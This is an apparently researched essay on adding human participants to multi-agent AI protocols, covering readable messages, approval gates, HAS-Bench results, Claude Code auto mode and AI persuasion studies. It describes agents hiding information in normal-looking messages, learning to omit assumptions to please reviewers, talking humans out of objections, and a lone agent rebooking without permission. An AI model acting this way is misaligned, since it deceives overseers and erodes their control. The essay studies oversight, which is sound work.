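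An objection should reach every agent that it affects. If five participants can all write to each other, they have 20 one-way links, eight of which connect to the buyer. With an approval gate run by the lead agent, the buyer has only two links, one for receiving the order and one for answering. The purchasing agents receive an objection only if the lead agent passes it on, and then only in the lead agent's words. If the buyer refuses an MCP request, only the server that sent it receives the refusal. If the buyer refuses to sign an AP2 mandate, the purchase stops, but the other three agents may continue as before. Developers can build a shared message board, such as the forum that Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents used, but these protocols have no standard form for an objection to a joint plan.

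The buyer can't change the plan without seeing it. A2A keeps each agent's plan private so that a supplier, for instance, doesn't have to reveal its pricing strategy to a customer. There is much less need for this privacy inside the hospital, since one institution owns all four purchasing agents. It could have them write their plan in a shared document that the buyer can edit. A hospital could build most of what a participant needs this way, with existing tools. But each hospital would have to do so separately, and its suppliers' agents would have no information about the document.

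### Messages a person can read

A human participant needs to be able to understand the messages they receive. A2A allows text, raw bytes, web links and structured data, so agents can follow its rules exactly while sending messages that a person can't understand.

Direction 14 of Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, "Interpretable machine language", addresses this problem. They expected readable messages to matter more as AI systems grew in number and scope. Besides helping people find errors, readable messages might help coordination between separate developers and make it easier to regulate communication with powerful systems already in use. They suggested occasional human checks, training that keeps machine language close to human language, and a program that constantly tests whether it can follow the conversation. The program could check every message using few resources, but the agents might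 learn to write for it rather than for people.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained two agents to bargain over books, hats and balls, which each valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised to get better deals. When both learned from the reward alone, their messages drifted away from human language, because the reward depended only on the deal. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed after the imitation stage and let only the other keep learning. Because its partner would not adapt to a new code, the learner had a reason to keep using ordinary language, much as it might with a human participant.

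Today's language models start with far more human writing, but some new systems communicate without words. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, processes them, and converts the result back into text. When two models talk, one has to write its message piece by piece and the other has to process it from the start. Passing the numbers directly avoids this work. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a connector that feeds one model's stored internal state into another, and reported that answers came at least twice as fast on average as with text and were somewhat more accurate. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that groups of agents sharing internal states ran about four times as fast as groups using text and produced 71 to 84 percent fewer output tokens, the fragments of words that models write.

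The inventors of these methods measured the savings themselves, on standard test questions. If similar savings appear in ordinary work, companies will have a strong reason to stop using text between agents. A person can't read or write an internal state, so a person couldn't participate in a group that communicated only by exchanging them. Engineers could add a program to translate, but the person couldn't compare its translation with the original.

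For now, a model usually can't use a different model's internal state without a connector trained for the purpose, and competing companies are reluctant to expose their agents' inner workings. The methods therefore suit agents with a single owner better than a market of agents with many owners. The single-owner case is still a serious concern for Critch and Krueger's argument, because Direction 13 is about one person or institution delegating to many systems.

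People may not understand what the agents are doing even when the messages are in plain English. Direction 14 includes a warning that training agents to satisfy human readers may accidentally teach them to deceive those readers. Suppose the saline agent can report "Everything is on track" or "I have assumed that the supplier will deliver on a public holiday, which it has done twice in five years". Busy buyers may rate the first message higher. If training rewards highly rated messages, the agent learns to leave out the assumption, even though nobody wanted it to hide anything.

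One remedy would be to reward the agent for being understood accurately instead of for satisfying the buyer. After reading a message, the buyer could predict what the agent will do next, and the agent would be rewarded if the prediction was right. Suppose reassuring messages please nine buyers in ten but let only five predict the next purchase, while fuller messages please six and let eight predict it. Switching the reward from satisfaction to correct predictions would then favour the fuller messages. Making predictions takes more of the buyer's time, and it would not reveal a plan that affects only purchases nobody asked about.

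Agents can also hide information in messages that look normal. Critch and Krueger mention CycleGAN, an image program that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. It stored details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint to notice, then used them to restore features that the map did not appear to contain. Its makers had rewarded it only for reproducing the original photograph. Agents that need to convey more than fits in a short, readable message might learn to do the same, though this example involved pictures and a single program.

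### A crowd of agents or a shared graph

Some researchers design for so many agents that nobody could read their messages. In *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, Chopra (2025) imagines a fan whose agent tries to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Two million other agents do the same, so the website crashes and prices jump. Agents that only use tools can't prevent this. If friends' agents talk to each other, the friends can sit together, but thousands of well-organised groups may still rush for the same night.

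Chopra proposes the Ripple Effect Protocol to prevent a harmful kind of herd behaviour. Agents pass small signals about their intentions through a network of contacts. An agent might learn that several unconnected groups are moving from Friday to Tuesday, and suggest Tuesday before the rush begins. People in this design are the users whose wishes the agents carry out. A fan can accept or reject Tuesday, but can't take part in the exchange of signals that made Tuesday attractive. If everyone's agent moves to Tuesday, the fan can't ask the others to spread out. However, a design that waited for two million people to read messages would be useless for preventing herd behaviour.

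Wu and colleagues start from the opposite end with HAS-Framework, which places people and agents in one graph. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them:

*G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* = *V*ₐ ∪ *V*ₕ

*V*ₐ is the set of agents, *V*ₕ the set of people, and *E* the set of links between them. Every agent and person has responsibilities, abilities, tool permissions, and limits on what they can see. Each link has a direction and a type, which determines whether one participant may message another, give it work, supervise it, hand over a task or intervene. These definitions supply the role that the other protocols leave out. In the hospital, a question about implants would go to the buyer and a question about drug safety to a pharmacist, whereas many systems would send both to a general "human input" box.

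People take part through clarification, which settles what the task is; feedback, which corrects unfinished work; and control, which covers approving, blocking or taking over an action. Either people or agents can start any of these, so the buyer doesn't have to wait for a question. HAS-Framework also describes the task much as the Dec-POMDP from Direction 13 does, with each participant seeing part of a shared world and choosing from its own set of actions.

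Putting a person in the graph does not give that person influence. HAS-Framework has five settings for human authority, and in the lowest the agents finish the task with no human involvement. Even in an equal partnership, the person's influence depends on the agents acting sensibly on what the person tells them. HAS-Framework is also a research system, which Wu and colleagues built to run their benchmark. They found that human involvement can help a great deal but that more of it is not always better. Companies that want agents from different owners to work together would still need common rules for human nodes, which A2A doesn't provide.

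### The case for a simple gate

Approval gates require little cooperation from the agents, an advantage that a place in the graph may lack. The agents in the previous section that sabotaged soup or blocked a corridor were poor partners, but ordinary code at a gate could still have stopped them without their cooperation. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly describes human approval as a deliberate gate in the path of execution, separate from the machinery that carries messages.

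Gates also leave clear records. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can show later what the user approved, what the merchant offered and whether the two matched. It would be much harder to determine who was responsible for a plan that a buyer and four agents worked out over 200 messages.

A gate also takes less of a person's time. Reading those 200 messages at ten seconds each would take the buyer 33 minutes, while checking the final order might take two minutes. A buyer who hasn't joined the discussion may also judge its outcome more independently, which matters because people in Shi and colleagues' study became worse at catching a model's errors after reading its suggested answers.

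These advantages shrink as the number of gates grows. Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, argues that people who must confirm every tool call tire of it, and that attackers can exploit this by flooding them with requests. Sorting requests by risk would help, but Ou says MCP has no standard way to do it, so every client has to invent its own. Ou wrote this in February 2026, and the list of changes in MCP's July version doesn't include a standard way to sort requests.

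A gate also works only if the buyer can see the danger in the request. It suits payments, where the amount and the recipient are most of what the buyer needs to know. It is much less suited to the slow shortage of bandages, because each weekly order looks reasonable. The hospital could use both methods, since approval is one of the forms of control in Wu and colleagues' graph. The buyer might help divide the budget on Monday and sign for the payments on Friday. AP2 already supports the signature, but the hospital would have to build most of what Monday's meeting needs.

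## Does adding a human improve results and safety in practice?

A hospital that lets its buyer into Monday's budget meeting has to pay for the buyer's time and extra software, so it needs some evidence that this helps. It might help in three ways. The wards might get better supplies for the same money. The agents might do less harm, for example by making fewer payments to suppliers that nobody has checked. Or people might find it easier to redirect the agents once the agents' habits have started to reinforce each other. Critch and Krueger's claim is about redirecting the agents, but nearly all the evidence is about better results and less harm.

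### The same tasks with and without a human

The most direct comparison comes from HAS-Bench, a test that Wu and colleagues built using their graph of people and agents. Its 397 tasks cover six areas: coding (115), telecoms support (100), retail support (94), airline support (31), research proposals (30) and bargaining (27). In one airline task, an agent has to rebook a customer on the cheapest flight for the next day. An agent working alone kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without permission. An agent that could ask questions learned that the customer wanted economy and waited for approval before making the change.

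Five language models each attempted every task once alone and once with a human they could ask for information, comments or permission. Wu and colleagues call this an "equal partnership", but the human mostly waited for the agent to ask.

With the human available, the models' task completion rate rose by 8.4 percentage points on average, and a score that gives partial credit rose by 11.5 points. The results behind these averages varied widely. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and its last two columns refer to tasks completed.

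| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Best area | Worst area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 | +20.5 | Research, +53.3 | Airline, −6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +13.7 | +19.2 | Research, +33.3 | Bargaining, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | +10.3 | Coding, +26.1 | Research and bargaining, 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | +7.0 | Retail, +13.8 | Airline, −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2 | +0.5 | None | Retail, −1.1 |

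The averages count each area equally, so the 30 research tasks weigh as much as the 115 coding tasks. If every task counts equally, GPT-4.1's gain shrinks from 16.9 points to 12.8.

A net gain can also hide tasks that an agent completed alone but failed with a human. GPT-4.1 completed five of the 31 airline tasks alone and three with the human. The published recovery rate implies that two of those three were tasks it had failed alone, so with the human it must have failed four of the five it had completed alone. Each model ran each task only once, so chance may explain some of this, but having someone to ask evidently affects an agent's other work.

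The human helped only agents that asked for help and could use the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a proposal in 87 percent of the research tasks, but it consulted the human less there than any model did in any area, and none of its proposals passed. Llama had the opposite problem in coding, where the human took about 41 percent of the steps but Llama produced gradable work in only 36 percent of the tasks.

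Wu and colleagues also tested a more active human, who volunteered prepared information at a fixed point without waiting for a question. They ran this version with GPT-4.1 on coding and research only. The share of tasks completed rose from 52.2 to 63.5 percent in coding and from 66.7 to 70 percent in research. In coding, 19 tasks that had failed with the quieter human now succeeded, while six that had succeeded now failed. In research, the figures were eight and seven. In the new failures, the information came too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it. The hospital's buyer could likewise distract the agents by bringing up a favourite supplier while they were still counting stock.

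The human's personality mattered too. When Wu and colleagues changed only that, the share of tasks completed varied by 63 percentage points in bargaining and 33 in research, but by less than 7 in the three customer-support areas. The human's share of the steps hardly changed with personality in any area, so the difference came from what the human did in those steps.

### Who the human was

GPT-4.1 played the human and graded most of the work. It was also the agent that gained most from the human's help, followed by a smaller version of the same model. The gains may therefore partly reflect how well the model works with itself. Wu and colleagues tried other models in the human's role on some of the tasks, but their main results all use GPT-4.1. A simulated human also answers at once, is always available and never loses patience unless instructed to. Four human reviewers checked 79 of the tasks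 and passed 91 percent of them, but they were judging whether the scenarios made sense, which doesn't establish that the simulated person was realistic.

The choice of tasks also favours the human. A panel of AI reviewers rejected any task that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could have completed in the same way on its own. This is reasonable for a test of collaboration, but it means the 8.4 points apply to work that needs a human and would be a poor guide to a week when the hospital's agents already knew everything relevant.

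In the customer-support tasks, the human also had facts that the lone agent couldn't get. Part of the gain came from those facts, and a well-written note at the start might have supplied many of them without anyone staying on call. Finally, all five models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer agents might need less help or ask better questions, and the results don't show which effect would be larger.

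### Deciding and creating

The largest body of evidence about real people is older still. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which apart from a small correction is

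*g* = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread. Compared with people alone, the combination did clearly better, with an average *g* of 0.64. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, it did worse, with an average of −0.23. If the better one scores 70 on some test and scores typically spread by 10 points, the combination scores about 67.7.

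The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, with a *g* of 0.46. The combination did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was the better performer, with a *g* of −0.54. This is a problem for proposals to add people to a group of capable agents, since AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023.

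The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or a picture, it did better by 0.19. The second figure comes from only 34 results and could easily be zero, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has some parts that suit people and others that suit machines, whereas in most of the decision tasks both partners did the whole job and the person then picked an answer. Signing the hospital's order on Friday is a decision of this kind, while drawing up the budget with the agents on Monday is closer to creating something, so the buyer is slightly more likely to be useful there.

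Adding a human to an AI system usually helped in HAS-Bench but often hurt in the older experiments. The tasks explain much of the difference. Wu and colleagues gave the human information or authority that the agent lacked. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that people and AI systems could each do alone, so the person was often giving a second opinion on the same evidence. A buyer who knows that a ward is about to close for repairs can contribute more than one who makes another guess from the agents' stock figures.

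### When to trust the machine

People often accept automated suggestions that they ought to check, which psychologists call automation bias. People also do the opposite, rejecting good advice because they distrust machines. Ahmed and colleagues attribute automation bias to output that sounds fluent, confident and objective, and link the distrust to seeing the machine make one obvious mistake.

In one experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection, adding people to an AI system lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Both tasks used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI system, so the AI system did better without them. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone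 and 90 percent with the AI system.

Suppose someone judging hotel reviews follows the AI system on a random share *q* of them and relies on their own judgement for the rest. Their accuracy in percent will be about

73*q* + 55(1 − *q*)

which comes to 69 when *q* is 0.78. In 100 reviews, this person would correct about three of the AI system's 27 mistakes and spoil about seven of its 73 right answers. They would suffer from both habits at once, letting most of the mistakes through and still overruling good advice. The participants may not have behaved exactly like this, but they did no better than someone who did. With the birds, random mixing could never have reached more than 81 percent, so those participants must have had some sense of when the AI system was wrong.

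Automation bias is easier to see in the cases the machine gets wrong. Shi and colleagues' participants did much worse on those cases after seeing Sonnet's suggested answers. Adding explanations is not an obvious fix. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, neither explanations nor confidence ratings from the AI system made a significant difference, and Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which detailed explanations overloaded people and made them rely on the machine more.

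*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that these experiments give participants too little chance to learn how to work with the AI system. A buyer who saw the results of every order for a year might learn that the saline agent is reliable and the glove agent overestimates demand. The experiments are also limited as evidence about human participants, because in more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. That is closer to an overseer's job than to a participant's. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI system in advance, and they produced too few results to support a conclusion.

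### A score for asking permission

In HAS-Bench, 35 tasks involved a sensitive action, such as a payment or a change to someone's booking. The share of these tasks that the models completed safely was 26.9 percentage points higher with a human than without, and all five models improved.

The definition of "safe" accounts for part of this. Wu and colleagues count a run as safe if the agent takes no protected action without a human's prior approval. Agents working alone had nobody to give approval, so they could score as safe only by taking no protected action. For example, a run in which a lone agent pays a customer the correct refund is unsafe, but the same payment is safe if a human approved it first.

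A further test with GPT-4.1 supports this reading. When the human could answer questions but not give permission, 51 percent of the runs were safe, and when the human could only comment on the agent's work, 54 percent were. When the human could only approve or refuse actions, all of them were safe. With all three kinds of help, 97 percent were safe, one task fewer than with approval alone. The safety score therefore depends mainly on having somebody to ask for permission.

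The agent respected the gate almost every time, which matters because a gate that agents ignore would be useless. But the score doesn't measure whether the human's answers were sensible. It would be perfect even if the human approved every request without reading it, as long as the agent kept asking. Testing whether approval prevents harm requires showing real people a harmful request and counting how many refuse it.

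### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless they had turned these prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

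Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. About 17 percent refused early in a session, and about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore seems to contribute, but it explains only part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. The decline is less certain than the overall figure because Anthropic's account omits how the vendor decided when to plant the command, and the sessions that reached 50 requests may have differed in other ways.

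Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through. If either could block a command, adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 percent.

The person adds so little partly because testers were less likely to catch the commands that the automated check missed. They refused only about 5 percent of those, compared with about 15 percent of the commands it blocked. Shi and colleagues' committees were better at catching what a model missed, but they judged one instruction at a time and had no other task to finish.

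In the earlier example, a person could veto four agents' plans. If that person were as inattentive as the testers, the veto would cut the share of harmful plans only from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent.

The testers may have been less careful than developers would be with a company's live database, because they were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and benefits when it runs longer without interruptions. It does not report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even with these caveats, 13.6 percent is very low for a safeguard that many companies treat as their main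 one.

### Plans and prompts

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of individual permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that people engage with a plan while it can still be changed, then approve the steps that follow from it with little scrutiny. The difference matters for the choice between using humans as a gate and including them as participants in the protocol.

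However, a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its use of the wrong programming library. Most individual commands are also routine, so a high approval rate is partly to be expected even if people read every request. The figures show where people push back, but not whether this makes anyone safer.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any damage was and whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

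These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when the two modes are equally dangerous. If each mode produced 63 harmful sessions in every 10,000, but the safety system flagged 1,000 sessions in the first mode and 2,625 in the second, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may prefer one of them. Both groups had a human user, so the comparison is between two kinds of gate, not between agents with and without a human.

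### How often people let agents run

Many users had stopped approving actions well before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by the time they had used it 750 times. In figures from summer 2026, a quarter of all interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

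Experienced users were still watching the agent, and interrupted it in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. This fits the argument that people learn to work with an AI system if they have the time. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users seem to have learned to get better work out of the agent, which doesn't necessarily make them better at spotting danger.

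The agent also stopped on its own, and on complicated tasks it paused to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Human participation of this kind depends on the agent's judgement about when to ask, as it did in HAS-Bench.

Anthropic also studied other companies' agents through the service that lets developers build on its models. About 73 percent of these agents' actions seemed to involve a human in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex, so humans were least involved in the work they would find hardest to follow. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and could see only part of each customer's system, so it may have missed people checking the results later.

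On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In Claude Code, approval passes back to the user if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but human approval is otherwise optional.

### Can people change the agents' course?

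None of these studies compares AI-only groups with groups that include a person on whether people can redirect the group.

| Evidence | Better results | Fewer harmful actions | Less runaway coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 397 tasks | Yes, with a simulated human | Only whether the agent had approval | No |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 106 experiments | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, planted commands | No | Yes, for one action at a time | No |
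| Anthropic, flagged sessions | No | Yes, but with no AI-only group | No |
| Anthropic, usage data | No | No | No |

The studies in which people played Overcooked with trained agents and those that used imitations of human players in Hanabi measured a shared score, so they belong with the evidence on better results.

HAS-Bench comes closest to the missing measurement, with 18 tasks in which the human changes the goal partway through. When the human could answer questions, comment and control actions, GPT-4.1 completed 44 percent of the tasks in this group that it had failed alone. When the human could do only one of these things, it completed between 11 and 33 percent. Of the six types of task, this was the only one in which all three kinds of help together beat the best single kind, which suggests that someone who wants to change a group's direction needs more than the right to refuse. The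 sample is tiny, though, and these agents had no settled habits to give up. When they failed to follow the new goal, it was probably because they weren't good enough at the task.

Claude Code's users can evidently interrupt an agent while they are watching it. But stopping or correcting one agent may have no effect on self-sustaining coordination if the others carry on and draw it back in.

A proper test would start with agents that have already settled into a pattern, such as the high prices in Fish and colleagues' market. Researchers could run one version with agents alone, one with a person who represents the customers and takes part in setting prices, and one with a person who only watches and can halt the trading. In each version, they would ask for a lower price, then record how many rounds the price took to fall and whether it stayed down. With agents alone, they would have to make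 this request through the agents' ordinary instructions. A fourth version would give an AI agent the same place and powers as the customers' representative, to show whether any benefit came from having a human there or from giving the customers a say.

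## When can a human participant make coordination worse?

In such a test, the customers' representative might make matters worse. People can disrupt a plan that was working, and agents can talk them into a bad one. Even a representative who does the job well might serve some customers at the expense of others.

### Two plans for two aircraft

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, the system assigns one to climb and the other to descend, and a recorded voice in each cockpit gives the crew its instruction.

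*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. At 21:34:49 a controller in Zurich, who had only just noticed the danger, told the Russian crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend, which the Boeing crew did. A Russian copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller then repeated his instruction. About 35 seconds after the TCAS advice, the two aircraft collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people aboard died.

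The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If the Russian crew had followed the TCAS instruction to climb, the aircraft would have moved apart.

A buyer could cause the same kind of failure in the hospital. Suppose the saline and glove agents agree that saline will use the only free loading bay on Tuesday and gloves on Wednesday. The buyer, who hasn't seen this agreement, tells the glove agent to bring its delivery forward a day. The instruction is reasonable, but both lorries now need the bay on Tuesday.

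TCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, and human pilots carried out its advice. But the same danger arises with AI systems when someone has authority over one member of a group and is not shown what the group has agreed. The controller could give orders, but he was not part of the exchange between the two aircraft. Nothing sent the TCAS advice to the ground, so he could not see it. The Boeing crew did not report their descent by radio until 23 seconds after the advice, and the controller missed the message because he was dealing with a third aircraft on another frequency.

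TCAS also responded poorly when a crew did the opposite of what it advised. Its designers let it reverse its advice only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals could make crews lose trust in it. One condition was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended at almost the same height, so TCAS did not reverse its advice. Instead, it advised the Boeing crew to descend faster and the Russian crew to climb faster. Agents that people can join would need a better response to someone who departs from the plan.

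A full participant would have received the advice, and the BFU recommended sending it to controllers automatically. But it doubted that this controller could have worked out a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending. Its first recommendation was that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The same objection applies to any human participant, however well informed, when a decision has to take effect within seconds, as in the last moments before the 2010 trading pause.

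The case against a human participant is much weaker for slower decisions. At Überlingen, a routine instruction one minute earlier would have kept the aircraft far enough apart that TCAS would never have reacted. The controller missed that chance while working alone at two workstations, with his radar in a reduced mode and his telephone lines out of order. Überlingen is also a single accident, and it doesn't show how many collisions controllers prevent.

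### Talking the buyer round

If the buyer opposes a plan, the agents can use every message to try to change the buyer's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how many more points the human persuaders moved opinion than these neutral chats did, and how many more points the AI systems moved it than the human persuaders did.

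| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching was eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

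In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI systems' advantage to how much information the systems supplied. The systems wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinion moved, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive. People were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

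These findings weaken the case for a veto. In the earlier example, a person who recognised 70 percent of harmful plans cut the share that went ahead from 10 percent to 3 percent. In the experiments, 48 percent of people who first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system. If the agents defended every harmful plan and talked the person out of 48 percent of the objections, the share that went ahead would rise from 3 percent to about 6.4 percent.

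The real figure could be much lower. The people in the experiments were chatting with strangers about public policy, whereas the buyer knows the hospital and has to answer to the wards if the saline runs out. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic. The effect had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, in most cases about ten months later. But the buyer only has to stay persuaded until the order goes out, and talks to the same agents every week. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

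One remedy is to slow the agents down. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. A protocol could set the same limits, which would also give the buyer more time to think, but the agents would still argue as well as a trained debater.

Another remedy is AI debate, in which a second AI system argues the opposite case and a human judge decides between the two. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports preliminary support for the main assumption behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The debates covered subjective questions, so the result may not hold for a technical dispute about a hospital's stock.

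Persuasion is a risk whenever a person reads what the agents write. The risk is greatest with full participation, because a buyer who spends Monday talking with four agents hears far more of their arguments than one who checks a finished order on Friday.

### Knowing what the buyer will accept

To work well with people, agents have to predict what people will do, want and accept. The same predictions would help the agents manipulate people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore urged researchers to put more effort into AI that could be safe and useful without modelling people.

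Their main concern is that human models make an AI system's work harder to check. They imagine an AI system that designs a city's public transport, and people who review the design before it is built. If the system knows a lot about transport but little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people tend to approve, it may have found a design that only looks good. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher the student's score, the less it shows about how well they know the subject.

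The same problem could arise with the hospital's orders. Suppose half of the agents' plans are good, and the buyer approves 90 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones. About 82 percent of the approved plans are then good. If the agents learn to make bad plans so appealing that the buyer approves 80 percent of them, that figure falls to about 53 percent, even though the buyer is as careful as before.

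Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. They write that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn one into the other. Garrabrant discussed this in 2021 with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and the transcript was published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Garrabrant said that a system that models people might turn into one that manipulates them, but he was more concerned that people who inspected a system's inner workings could not tell which it was doing.

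Shah thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. This seems to weaken Critch and Krueger's suggestion further, since working alongside a person requires a lot of such modelling.

But Shah also gave the main argument on the other side. If people supervise how an AI system reasons, the system will learn about people in order to satisfy them. Keeping it ignorant of people would therefore mean giving up that supervision, which he thought could make AI much safer. He also doubted that systems with so little knowledge of people could do enough useful work, though he favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering over sales and marketing. Garrabrant claimed only a small chance that systems without human models could be enough to save the world, but thought this neglected option deserved more work.

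The objection applies less to today's language-model agents, because they learned about people from human writing before they joined any protocol. Excluding the buyer would not remove that knowledge. The objection matters more for agents that learn only by playing with copies of themselves, which might otherwise know almost nothing about people. Even these agents don't always need a detailed model of humans to be good partners. For example, agents trained with off-belief learning played Hanabi well with the human proxies, without using any human games.

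The objection is strongest when agents are trained on the approval of the same person who checks their plans. A hospital could avoid this by having someone else judge the results, such as ward staff who see what arrives.

### Somebody to blame

A nominal human participant can be worse than none if others take bigger risks because they are told that a person approved every action. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved more than 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. A company with similar reviewers could still truthfully give that assurance.

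Suppose a hospital lets its agents place £1,000 of orders a week and leaves the rest to careful staff. If a tenth of the agents' spending goes to fraudulent suppliers, the hospital loses £100 a week. The hospital then gives its human buyer a veto, and its managers feel safer, so they let the agents spend £10,000 a week. If the buyer stops 13.6 percent of the fraudulent spending, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the weekly loss rises to £864. The buyer catches some fraud, but far too little to offset the agents' extra spending.

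The buyer may also take the blame for the losses. Elish (2016) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation. According to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, her examples come from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. In aviation, the focus stayed on human responsibility even as autopilots took over more of the flying. *This morning’s Observer column* applies the idea to the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

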